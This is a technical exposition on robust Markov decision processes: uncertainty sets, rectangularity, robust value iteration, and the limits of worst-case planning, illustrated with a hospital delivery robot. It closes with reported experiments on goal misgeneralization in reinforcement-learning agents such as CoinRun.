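An MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever it returns to the same state. Nature therefore cannot do more harm by changing the dynamics between visits, so a policy that is safe against any fixed error in the set is equally safe against errors that vary over time.

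When the agent's policy is no longer fixed, the best worst-case values satisfy a robust Bellman equation. For an sa-rectangular set, it is

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) ( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ]

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. For an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses a probability π(a|s) for each action, and nature responds with one combination for the whole state:

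V(s) = max over π(·|s) of [ min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ]

Here the sum runs over both actions and next states.

Value iteration solves either equation by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. For an sa-rectangular set, the steps are:

1. Set V(s) to any starting value, such as 0, in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝒫(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).
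3. Set the new V(s) to the highest of these worst-case values among the actions available in s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than ε(1−γ). Every value is then within ε of the correct one.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest worst-case value.

This converges for the same reason as ordinary value iteration. If two guesses differ by at most D in any state, then for any action and any distribution, the expected values of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) differ by at most γD. Taking the minimum over distributions and the maximum over actions can't make this difference larger. So each round multiplies the distance between the current guess and the true solution by at most γ.

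Grand-Clément's formula gives an upper bound of 199 rounds at γ = 0.95 and 1,152 at γ = 0.99, if ε = 0.01 and the first round changes no value by more than 10. At γ = 0.95, the worst-case value of the resulting policy is at most 0.38 below the best possible.

The extra work is in step 2, and for many sets it is small. If 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution whose L1 error from the estimate is at most β, the worst distribution is found by moving β/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst next state. In the opening example, β is 0.6, so 0.3 of the probability moves from success to failure.

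Value iteration needs a list of all the states, which is impossible for most robots and games. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust a policy's parameters a little at a time. Robust versions alternate between searching for bad dynamics and improving the policy against them. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) extended this approach to systems that change continuously rather than in steps. In its experiments, robust methods designed for discrete steps performed poorly on continuous systems.

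### What the optimal policies look like

Grand-Clément shows that if an s-rectangular set is also closed and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, then some optimal policy is both stationary and uniformly optimal. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A uniformly optimal policy has the best possible worst-case value from every start state and every mixture of start states. The policies that standard algorithms find for an ordinary MDP are also uniformly optimal.

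The optimal policy may have to randomize. In the lift example, a robot that always uses the same lift delivers nothing if that lift never works. A robot that chooses a lift by coin toss before each trip delivers half its parcels on average, whatever p is. If a delivery earns 1 point, each round trip takes two steps and γ is 0.95, this policy has a value of about 4.9 points out of a possible 9.7, and no other policy has a higher worst-case value.

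For an sa-rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomize, and the set doesn't have to be convex. Nature can choose the worst case for each action separately, so the agent gains nothing by mixing actions.

Convexity matters in the lift example because without it the robot can do better by remembering earlier trips. Suppose one lift is permanently broken, so p is either 0 or 1. The robot can pick a lift at random on the first trip and switch if it fails, and every later delivery will succeed. This policy guarantees about 9.3 points, almost twice as much as tossing a coin every time. The convex set also includes p = 0.5, where earlier trips give no information about the next one.

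So making the set convex to simplify the computation may also remove the agent's reason to learn from experience. A planner with the convex set would keep tossing a coin to choose a lift, even after one lift had failed on every attempt.

In the convex case it also doesn't matter whether the agent or nature chooses first, so the set contains worst-case dynamics P* for which the robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy. In the gate example, P* has both probabilities at 0.6. Robust planning is therefore equivalent to planning with one pessimistic model, but the planner has to find that model, which depends on the rewards and on γ. Even knowing P* may not be enough to find the robust policy. In the lift example, P* has p = 0.5, which makes all policies equally good, so an ordinary planner using P* would have no reason to toss the coin.

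### Why a weaker assumption rarely works

Rectangularity is a strong assumption, since it rules out any single unknown that affects several states. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions that still allow dynamic programming. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that no weaker condition works for closed convex sets if dynamic programming has to find a fixed policy's worst-case value for every reward function, start-state distribution and discount factor. Grand-Clément's 2026 notes prove the same for finding the best policy.

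The robust Bellman equation takes the minimum separately in each state, so it gives the same answer for a set 𝒫 as for the smallest rectangular set that contains 𝒫. If 𝒫 isn't rectangular, the larger set includes some combination of worst cases that can't occur together under any dynamics in 𝒫. For some reward functions, the equation's answer will depend on that impossible combination and will be too low.

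The notes also prove that if a closed convex set isn't s-rectangular, there is some reward function and discount factor for which no policy is optimal from every start-state distribution. One of their examples, slightly simplified, lasts a single day and has two states that share an unknown chance of rain p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In one state, the agent runs an ice-cream stall that earns 1 point if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. In the other, the agent can decline to bet or bet on rain, winning 1 point if it rains and losing 1 point if it stays dry.

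If the agent is sure to start in the betting state, it should decline, because a bet loses 1 point if it stays dry. But if it is equally likely to start in either state, its expected score when it bets with probability b is

½(1 − p) + ½b(2p − 1)

With b = ½, this is ¼ whatever p is, but with b = 0 it falls to zero if rain is certain. Betting half the time is the best policy because it insures against rain at the stall. The right behaviour in the betting state therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start somewhere else. Under a rectangular set, it could rain at the stall and stay dry for the bet, so betting would provide no insurance and the agent should always decline.

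These results are about what holds for *every* reward function, and a particular problem may be easier. Grand-Clément and colleagues found several non-rectangular sets for which dynamic programming works if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. They also proved that a rectangular set can replace each of these and give every policy the same worst-case value, so the extra flexibility doesn't affect planning. The hospital's penalty for a fall, as written, depends on the next state, so this exception doesn't cover it.

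Errors in different states often share a cause, such as the weather. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets lead to overly cautious policies when errors are linked in this way. However, finding the worst case over a general set is NP-hard.

### Building the set from data

Designers usually estimate each distribution from observed frequencies and include in the uncertainty set every distribution within some distance of that estimate, p̂. Common distances are the L1 error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Grand-Clément suggests reducing the set's radius as the number of observations grows.

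If the set contains the true dynamics with probability at least 95 percent over the random data used to build it, then, with probability at least 95 percent, the robust policy's true value is at least as high as the worst-case value the planner calculated. This guarantee holds because, whenever the true dynamics are in the set, the policy does at least as well under them as under the worst member of the set.

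The choice of distance affects how much data a planner needs. Suppose the hospital robot has crossed a stretch of floor 100 times without slipping, so the estimated slip risk is zero. To get 95 percent confidence that the slip risk isn't above the top of the range, engineers could use either of these sets:

- *L1 ball:* the L1 error is at most √(2 ln 20 / n), where n is the number of crossings. For n = 100, this allows a slip risk of up to 12 percent.
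- *KL ball:* KL(p̂ ‖ p) is at most (ln 20)/n. For n = 100, this allows a slip risk of up to 3 percent.

The KL ball is much tighter because 100 successes in a row would be very unlikely if the slip risk were 12 percent. The L1 ball uses the same radius for every estimate, so it has to allow for the larger random variation of probabilities near one half. The robot prefers the corridor once it can rule out a slip risk above about 2.8 percent. This takes 105 slip-free crossings with the KL ball and about 1,860 with the L1 ball.

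The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. The version above, KL(p̂ ‖ p), allows for outcomes that have never occurred. The reverse, KL(p ‖ p̂), is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p̂. An engineer who used the reverse after 100 safe crossings would get a set containing only a slip risk of zero, however large the radius.

A guarantee for the whole problem requires every estimate to be within its range at once. With 1,000 uncertain state-action pairs, one safe method is to divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error equally among them. This replaces ln 20 with ln 20,000, so after 100 safe crossings the KL ball includes slip risks of up to about 9 percent instead of 3 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the data came from the deployment environment. If the robot made all its crossings in the morning, when the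 floor was dry, they are weak evidence about the slip risk in the evening.

Engineers without enough data might use a single radius for every state, but the hospital robot could then still choose to cross the wet floor. Suppose nature may add 3 percentage points to the slip risk on the mopped floor and nowhere else. The corridor's worst-case value is then about 6.5, just below the detour's 6.6, so the robot takes the detour. If nature may instead add 3 points at every step before delivery, the detour loses more value, because the robot might fall at any of its eight steps and the corridor has only four. The corridor is then worth about 1.9 and the detour about −4, so the robot crosses the wet floor. The corridor still has the higher worst-case value if nature may add 20 points at every step, which is enough to cover the true slip risk.

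Robust planning protected the robot only when the uncertainty set reflected where the model was more likely to be wrong. Making the set larger lowered the robot's worst-case estimates but did not make its choice safer.

### Robustness as a penalty

For some sets, a planner can skip the search for the worst distribution and subtract a penalty instead. For an L1 ball of radius β, if the best next state has at least β/2 of the probability to lose, the worst-case expected value is

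estimated expected value − (β/2) × (value of the best next state − value of the worst)

where each next state's value includes the reward for reaching it. In the opening example, this is 9 − 0.3 × 10 = 6. The proof of the simulation lemma contains the same quantity, except that it assumes the largest gap in value that could exist anywhere, while the robust planner uses the actual gap between the possible next states.

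Adding a penalty to an objective to make the solution more stable is called regularization. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved a general version of the equivalence for s-rectangular balls. For balls measured by Euclidean distance, with radius α_R for the rewards in a state and α_P for its transition probabilities, the robust value of a policy satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation with this penalty subtracted in each state:

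α_R ‖π(·|s)‖ + γ α_P ‖V‖ ‖π(·|s)‖

‖π(·|s)‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of action probabilities, and ‖V‖ is the length of the list of all state values. With two actions, ‖π(·|s)‖ is 1 if the policy always picks the same one and about 0.71 if it picks each half the time. The penalty therefore favours randomizing, as in the lift example. The penalty uses ‖V‖ rather than the gap between next states because these balls don't require the altered probabilities to add up to 1.

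Using the penalty is much faster than solving the minimization problems. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues calculated the robust value of a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving the minimization problems. Both methods gave the same value. An ordinary, non-robust calculation took 0.008 seconds. Finding a policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and about 100 seconds or more without it. The gap would probably be smaller against a method designed for a particular set, such as the simple shift of probability for L1 balls.

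The convergence proof requires the ball's radius α_P to be below (1−γ)/(γ√|S|), where |S| is the number of states. With 25 states, that limit is about 0.022 at γ = 0.9 and 0.002 at γ = 0.99, so a far-sighted planner can guard against only very small errors in this way. The radius also can't exceed a second quantity, whose meaning Derman and colleagues call unclear. This works out to the smallest transition probability in that state, which is zero if any next state is impossible. The proof therefore excludes most models of physical environments, since a robot usually can't get from one end of a building to the other in a single step.

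The equivalence also helps explain why policies often cope well with disturbances when they are trained with a bonus for keeping actions random, as many algorithms do. Derman and colleagues show that such a bonus is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a certain set of *rewards*. Protection against wrong dynamics needs a penalty that also depends on the values of the states, and the bonus does not depend on them. A hospital robot that believes the floor is dry and receives a small bonus of this kind will sometimes take the detour, but it will still cross the wet floor on most evenings.

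## Theory: what worst-case planning leaves unprotected

A robust policy has a guarantee for every member of its uncertainty set. The standard methods need that set to be rectangular, which means the worst case in one state never restricts the worst case in another. But real errors often share a cause. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of a patient's genetic background, which affects many steps in the course of a disease. A planner that ignores such links can choose badly even when the true dynamics are in its set.

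### Errors that share a cause

The example of the ice-cream stall and the bet on rain shows the harm this can do. The agent is equally likely to start at the stall, which earns 1 point if it doesn't rain, or at the betting table, where a bet on rain wins or loses 1 point. The chance of rain, p, is unknown but the same in both places. In Grand-Clément's full version, γ is 0 and the agent can also keep the stall closed, but doing so loses 1 point, so its only real decision is how often to bet.

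| Policy at the betting table | Guarantee if p is shared | Guarantee if each state has its own p |
|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | 0 |
| Bet half the time | ¼ | −¼ |
| Always bet | 0 | −½ |

A planner that gives each state its own p always declines to bet and calculates a worst case of 0 points. That figure is correct for its policy, which earns nothing if rain is certain. But rejecting the option of betting half the time is a mistake, because that policy guarantees ¼ point.

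The guarantee of ¼ also depends on the agent sticking to its plan. Once the agent knows it is at the betting table, betting half the time could lose half a point on average, so declining is the best robust choice. An agent that replans at that point will decline, and the guarantee for the whole problem drops back to 0.

Ignoring a link can also make the hospital robot too cautious. Suppose the cleaners mop one of two stretches of the corridor each evening, which raises the slip risk there to 2 percent, and the robot doesn't know which one. The corridor is worth about 7.1 points either way, compared with 6.6 for the detour. A rectangular planner has to allow for both stretches being wet, even though only one ever is. This lowers the corridor's value to about 6.1, so the robot takes the detour and loses half a point.

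### Why linked errors are hard to plan for

Planning with the linked set itself would remedy this, but for general sets, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. A method that always did this quickly would also give quick methods for a huge family of problems for which none is known.

Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. Take a map of n towns joined by one-way roads, and ask whether some round trip visits every town exactly once. Such a trip is a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether a map has one is a well-known NP-hard problem. The proof turns the map into a robust MDP:

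1. The towns are the states. The agent has no choices to make and earns 1 point whenever it is in its home town.
2. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of the roads into each town.
3. Nature tries to keep the agent's value as low as possible, which means keeping it away from home.

The condition on the roads *into* each town links the states and implies that the agent gets home at least once every n steps on average. Discounting makes irregular returns worth more than regular ones with the same average, so the lowest conceivable value is 1/(1−γⁿ), for an agent that comes home exactly every n steps. Nature can achieve this only if the map has a Hamiltonian cycle. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is 2.91 if there is such a cycle and 5.26 if the roads only allow trips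 back and forth between pairs of towns. Anyone who could always compute the worst-case value could therefore tell whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so the problem may well be easy to solve for a particular hospital. But there is a general trade-off. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that moving away from sa-rectangular sets makes the robust value less conservative but the associated problems harder.

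### Special kinds of linked sets

Researchers have looked for linked sets that avoid this difficulty. In an *r-rectangular* set, each transition distribution is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, called factors, and nature chooses each factor separately. For example, one factor might describe what happens on a slippery surface and be part of the mixture for every tile of the corridor.

If rewards don't depend on the next state, these sets are easy to plan with, but the plans are as conservative as they would be without the link. Every state ranks the next states the same way from best to worst, so nature can make each factor as bad as possible for all states at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that this undermines the practical case for such sets, which were introduced to make robust planning less conservative. In the rain example the link does matter, because rain is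 bad for the stall and good for the bet. But once rewards depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, by a proof that Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding.

Another approach limits how often the dynamics can depart from the estimate. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most k departures in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, and ordinary dynamic programming then works again. *k-rectangular* sets generalize this to any problem in which the dynamics seen so far leave at most k different sets of possible dynamics for the remaining states. The enlarged problem has at most k times as many states as the original.

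A serious limitation is that the agent has to know when a departure has happened. A robot that slips can't tell whether the floor was wet, where slips are common, or dry, where they are rare. Grand-Clément adds that k can be very large for some simple sets, and that it is unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to problems without a fixed end.

Limiting the number of errors doesn't necessarily improve the choice either. When the slip risk could be 3 percentage points higher at every step, the worst-case value was about 1.9 for the corridor and about −4 for the detour. If the risk can be higher at only one step per run, the values are about 6.3 and 4.9. Both are higher, but the robot still crosses the wet floor, because the set doesn't mark the mopped stretch as the most likely place for an error.

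Kumar and colleagues instead limit the combined size of all the errors. Their set contains all dynamics P for which ‖P − P̂‖ₚ is at most β, where P̂ is the estimate and the subscript p sets how length is measured (p = 2 gives Euclidean length). They point out that the usual proof of NP-hardness needs sets with many separate constraints, and this set has only one. The allowed error can be divided among the states and actions in infinitely many ways, and each fixed division gives an sa-rectangular set, which is easy to plan for. The full set is the union of these sets.

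For each division, the worst error has a simple form. Nature moves probability away from the same next states and toward the same others everywhere, and only the amount varies. The worst-case value of a policy is then

ordinary value − γ × max over b, k of [ (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b) ]

Here b lists the size of the error in each state, and k is the common direction in which probability moves. The ordinary values of the states are in v, and the expected discounted number of visits to each state is in d. For each starting state, v_b gives the discounted total of errors the agent would meet. The product d·b shows where nature uses its budget, since an error matters more in states the policy visits often.

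Kumar and colleagues' algorithms based on this formula did much better than brute-force search. The algorithms only evaluate a given policy, and β has to be small enough that no altered probability becomes negative. Showing that one hardness proof doesn't apply doesn't prove that the problem is easy, and Kumar and colleagues call it "potentially tractable".

Policy-gradient methods can also handle linked sets, but with weaker guarantees. Veeravalli and colleagues cite a 2026 algorithm by Li and coauthors that converges on such sets, though its guarantee is worse by an extra factor. They also cite Kitamura and coauthors, who that same year questioned whether a policy that no small change can improve is close to the best one overall, a property many convergence proofs rely on.

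### Finding out which world it is

All these planners settle on a policy in advance, but an agent can also learn while it acts. In Grand-Clément's version of the example with one permanently broken lift, γ is 0.9. Tossing a coin before each trip guarantees about 2.37 points, while remembering which lift worked on the first trip guarantees about 4.29. A robot that knew from the start which lift worked would get 4.74. The learning robot loses half of its first delivery, or 0.45 points, however long it works, while the coin-tossing robot loses half of every delivery.

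Wang and Si prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximize long-run average reward per step. They assume that the dynamics can be any member of the uncertainty set but stay fixed for the whole run. If a learning policy's regret per step shrinks to zero under every member of the set, its long-run average reward is the best possible in whichever environment it is in, so no policy can have a better worst case. The set doesn't have to be rectangular, and the agent doesn't have to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the worst case.

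Such a policy exists if the agent can always get back to the states that matter. Wang and Si show what happens otherwise, using an agent that makes a single choice. One action leads permanently to a state that earns 1 point per step and the other to a state that earns nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can find out only by choosing, so learning can't protect it from an irreversible mistake, and no policy can guarantee an average above ½.

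The average-reward criterion also gives no weight to anything that happens only a finite number of times. A hospital robot that fell a thousand times while learning and never again would have the same long-run average as one that never fell. Wang and Si acknowledge that early performance can be arbitrarily poor and that the total shortfall of typical learning algorithms grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

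The assumption that the fault stays in one lift also matters. If the fault can move to the other lift after the first trip, a robot that always uses the same lift can count on only 0.45 points, while the coin-tossing robot can still count on 2.37.

### An uncertain discount factor

Worst-case planning could in principle cover the discount factor too. Suppose a run continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends, with no reward afterwards. The expected total of undiscounted rewards then equals the usual discounted sum. Grand-Clément notes that this was the original interpretation of γ in the 1950s. Under this interpretation, uncertainty about γ is uncertainty about how soon the run will end, and a planner could plan for the worst γ in a range.

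If rewards are never negative, a lower γ reduces the value of every plan, so the worst case is always the smallest γ in the range. If rewards are never positive, the worst case is always the largest γ. Either way, the robust planner behaves exactly like an ordinary planner with that γ.

This makes its choice depend on losses that shouldn't matter, because they are the same whatever it does. Suppose the robot can make a delivery worth 10 points now or wait for one worth 20 points ten steps later, and the discount factor γ lies between 0.9 and 0.99. In the lower half of the table, the robot also loses 1 point per step, whichever delivery it chooses.

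| Plan | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 7.0 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Deliver now, with running costs | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Wait, with running costs | −3.0 | −81.9 | −81.9 |

At any fixed γ, the running costs lower the value of both plans equally, so they don't affect which plan is better. This is why *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) can assume non-negative rewards without loss of generality. When nature chooses γ, the same costs make the robot wait instead of delivering now. The agent that earned 1 point per step for running and 20 points for shutting down would shut down under this rule, but it would keep running if someone subtracted 1 point from every step, including those after shutdown.

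If γ really is a chance of survival, this behaviour makes some sense, because running costs make a long run worse than a short one and nature does the most harm by prolonging it. But a designer who hesitates between 0.9 and 0.99 is usually unsure how much weight later events deserve. No fact about the world would settle that, so there is no true γ for nature to pick. The two columns also use different scales, because the weights on all future steps add up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and to 100 at γ = 0.99, so comparing −3 in one column with −82 in the other doesn't show which γ is worse for the designer.

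Regret avoids part of this problem because it compares each plan with the best plan *at the same γ*, so the running costs cancel. Delivering now can fall short of that best plan by up to 8.1 points and waiting by only 3.0, so the robot waits with or without the costs. A planner that minimizes regret still has to weigh points in one column against points in the other.

Averaging is another option when the uncertainty is about termination. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that a reward at step h should then be weighted by the probability that the run lasts at least h steps. If discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are equally likely, a reward ten steps away gets a weight of about 0.63, so waiting is worth 12.5 points and the robot waits. Running costs again make no difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives hyperbolic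 discounting this way, from a particular probability distribution over a constant termination rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes the resulting policies as robust to the risk of termination, but they are robust only on average, with no worst-case guarantee.

Even a correct chance of termination can distort the designer's objective. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that should only maximize their chance of success. If a run ends as soon as the agent succeeds, discounting adds an unintended preference for early success. At γ = 0.99, a plan that succeeds 90 percent of the time after 10 steps scores 0.81, and one that succeeds 95 percent of the time after 20 steps scores 0.78. Setting γ to 1 removes this preference in tasks that are sure to end.

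A single γ also implies that the agent can't influence when the run ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that this may be inaccurate if termination depends on states or actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an observer, possibly human, who becomes more likely to stop the agent as its costs accumulate. The discount factor then depends on what the agent has done so far. A range of fixed γ values, however wide, therefore can't represent an operator who switches off the robot after its third near miss.

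For designers who want an agent to value the distant future, robust planning can remove the need to pick an exact γ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* shows that for common sa-rectangular sets, including those based on the L1 error, the robust policy is the same for every γ above some threshold. This doesn't help a designer who wants a short horizon.

### Errors outside the set

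A robust policy's guarantee is only as likely to hold as the uncertainty set is to contain the true dynamics. Theory often assumes that the set does contain them. *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (2023), for example, makes this assumption when comparing robust and ordinary planning. If the hospital's engineers allow for slip risks of up to 2 percent but the real risk is 20 percent, the robot crosses the mopped floor with a "guaranteed" value of about 7.1 and actually gets −2.5.

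Robust planning can steer an agent toward dangers that its designers overlooked. Suppose two plans look equally good on the estimated dynamics and both are dangerous, but the uncertainty set includes the danger in only one of them. The planner will choose the other plan. This is a form of model exploitation in which the planner exploits gaps in the uncertainty set.

Some common sets have such gaps built in. A planner that judges each action by the worst 5 percent of its outcomes is equivalent to one that plans for the worst case when any estimated probability could be up to 20 times higher. An estimated slip risk of 0.1 percent can then rise only to 2 percent, which isn't enough to send the robot on the detour, and an estimate of zero stays at zero.

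Missing states are a more basic problem, because nature can only move probability among states the designer has listed. If the robot's model has no state in which the stock in the cold store is spoiled, no uncertainty set over that model will make the robot close the door. Designers can add a catch-all state called "something else went wrong", but they have to decide how likely it is after each action and how bad it is. If they make this state equally likely at every step, the robot will favour short routes, including the one across the wet floor.

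Missing actions cause similar problems. A robot that can't ask a nurse whether the floor is wet has to either risk crossing it or take a detour, and planning more carefully for the worst case doesn't give it the option of asking.

Worst-case planning partly protects against an environment that reacts to the agent. With an s-rectangular convex set, the guarantee holds even if the dynamics change during the run, as long as they stay in the set. But it is hard to know which dynamics to include. If the robot always stops for people, visitors may learn to step in front of it, and children may do so as a game. Data from before the robot arrived contain none of this behavior, so a set built from those data probably won't account for it.

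Planning for the worst case over a set of dynamics does not protect against a wrong reward. The flat penalty of 0.05 per crossing was equivalent to the hospital's penalty for falls only in the dry simulator. With the correct reward, the robot takes the detour once its worst case includes a slip risk of about 3 percent. With the flat penalty, it takes the detour only at about 18 percent, because it then loses only the delivery when it falls. Planning for a high enough slip risk can still produce the right route here, but only by exaggerating that risk to make up for the wrong reward.

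Designers can also put rewards in an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément shows that the problem stays tractable if only the rewards are uncertain, even when the errors are linked across states, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights. If the dynamics are uncertain too, and rewards depend on the next state, as the hospital robot's penalty for falling does, evaluating a policy becomes NP-hard even for convex s-rectangular sets. As with dynamics, the set has to contain the reward people want.

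### Too much caution

Making the set larger closes some of these gaps, but the agent may then do nothing useful. If the robot can stay in the store for 0 points, and nature can add about 4 percentage points to the slip risk at every step, both routes have a worst-case value below zero, so the robot never leaves. Engineers who need parcels delivered will be tempted to shrink the set until the robot moves, even if they have learned nothing new about the floor. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the main challenge of robust optimization as building a set that keeps the problem tractable without being overly conservative.

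Kumar and colleagues argue that rectangular sets are bound to be too cautious in large problems. They compare a limit on the total error to a ball, and the smallest rectangular set containing it to a cube. The corners of the cube represent environments in which every estimate is badly wrong at once. The ball fills about 0.25 percent of the cube in ten dimensions and about one part in 40 million in twenty.

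These figures overstate the effect on planning, because a robust planner considers only the worst point in the set, not the set's volume. If a policy's value depends equally on n small errors, the worst corner of the cube is √n times as bad as the worst point of the ball. With 100 errors, the rectangular planner subtracts ten times as much for uncertainty as one using the ball. This difference is still large, and it comes entirely from assuming that all the errors take their worst values at once.

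One reply is to use information about which dynamics are likely. Grand-Clément shows that if the dynamics are drawn afresh at every step, a planner who knows their whole distribution has no advantage over one who knows only the average. If they are drawn once and stay fixed, the distribution does matter, and the agent can learn which dynamics it faces. But finding the policy with the best average value is intractable in general, even with only two possible dynamics.

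A softer approach allows any dynamics but adds a penalty that grows with their distance from the estimate. For each policy, the planner finds the dynamics that minimize the expected return plus this penalty, then chooses the policy with the highest minimum. An implausible disaster therefore affects the choice only if it is bad enough to outweigh its penalty. Someone still has to choose the size of the penalty, which raises the same questions as choosing the size of the set.

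The Bayesian approach updates the uncertainty set as the agent observes more, so the agent can become less cautious where the data justify it. Wang and Si have a related method for average reward. Their agent starts with the best policy for the worst-case dynamics and keeps testing whether its observations fit those dynamics. If the observations don't fit, it switches to a learning algorithm for a while. Its total reward never falls more than a constant amount below the worst-case benchmark, a much better guarantee than pure learning algorithms can provide.

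An agent can only test its assumptions about what it encounters. If the worst-case policy sends a hospital robot on a detour around a mopped floor, the robot never touches that floor, so it never observes anything that would contradict a pessimistic estimate of the slip risk. It could keep taking the detour for years after the cleaners changed their schedule. The guarantee would still hold, because it covers only the worst-case value. Improving on that value would require someone to check the floor.

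## Controlled experiments: start states and training levels

A wrong start-state distribution does not hurt an exact planner with the right dynamics, because its policy is optimal from every start state. But the hospital robot trained in an empty corridor drove too fast among visitors, because it learned from experience and its training rewarded it only for doing well on average.

To see how much this can cost, let L(s) be the loss from start state s, meaning the best possible value from s minus the value that the learned policy gets there. If training ends within ε of the best average value, then

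Σ μ₀(s) L(s) ≤ ε

Losses can't be negative, so a group of start states with total probability q can have an average loss of at most ε/q. For example, if the robot's average score is within 0.05 points of the best, then ε is 0.05. If one training run in ten starts among visitors, the robot can lose at most 0.5 points on average in those runs. If one in a thousand does, it can lose up to 50 points on average, as much as the penalty for a collision. If none do, the formula sets no limit.

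Such a loss can be a capability failure or an alignment failure. A program that stored a separate action for each state would probably act incompetently in a state it had never visited. A neural network applies what it learned in training to new states, so it can still act skilfully but bring about the wrong outcome.

### Levels as start states

Experimenters usually vary whole levels, such as mazes with different walls and objects, instead of only the agent's starting position. Each level has its own dynamics, since a wall changes where a step leads. But if the state includes the level, as in (maze 12, top row), one set of dynamics covers every level. The maze number never changes during a run, so a wrong mix of training levels becomes a wrong start-state distribution.

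Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that one policy can then be optimal in every level, because it observes which level it is in and can do whatever is best there.

This holds only if the agent can see the difference. If a sign always marks the wet floor, a robot that trained on too few evenings with signs has a start-state problem, which more such evenings will fix. If wet and dry floors look the same, no single policy is best for both, and the robot still has a dynamics problem.

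### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but in every training level, running to the end also got the coin.

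Someone looking only at the score could miss this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, compared with 56 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek the coin out, and may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

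Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to steer a mouse through a maze to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

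In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether that was wrong depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training reward didn't distinguish between the two.

Langosco and colleagues also built a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns points only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

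To separate such cases from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how well the agent's behaviour is explained by pursuing some reward and by following a rule not optimized for anything. They count a low score as goal misgeneralization if pursuing a reward makes the observed behaviour more probable. In a small gridworld, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

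It can also be hard to identify a learned goal by examining the agent's internals. The CoinRun agent had an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated how valuable each situation was. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, with or without a coin. But when the experimenters made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times. A designer who used the critic to predict the agent's behavior would have been wrong.

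### Choosing training levels by regret

A designer who doesn't know that "go right" is a possible wrong goal has no reason to move the coin, even in two percent of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore ask whether a training method could find the informative levels on its own.

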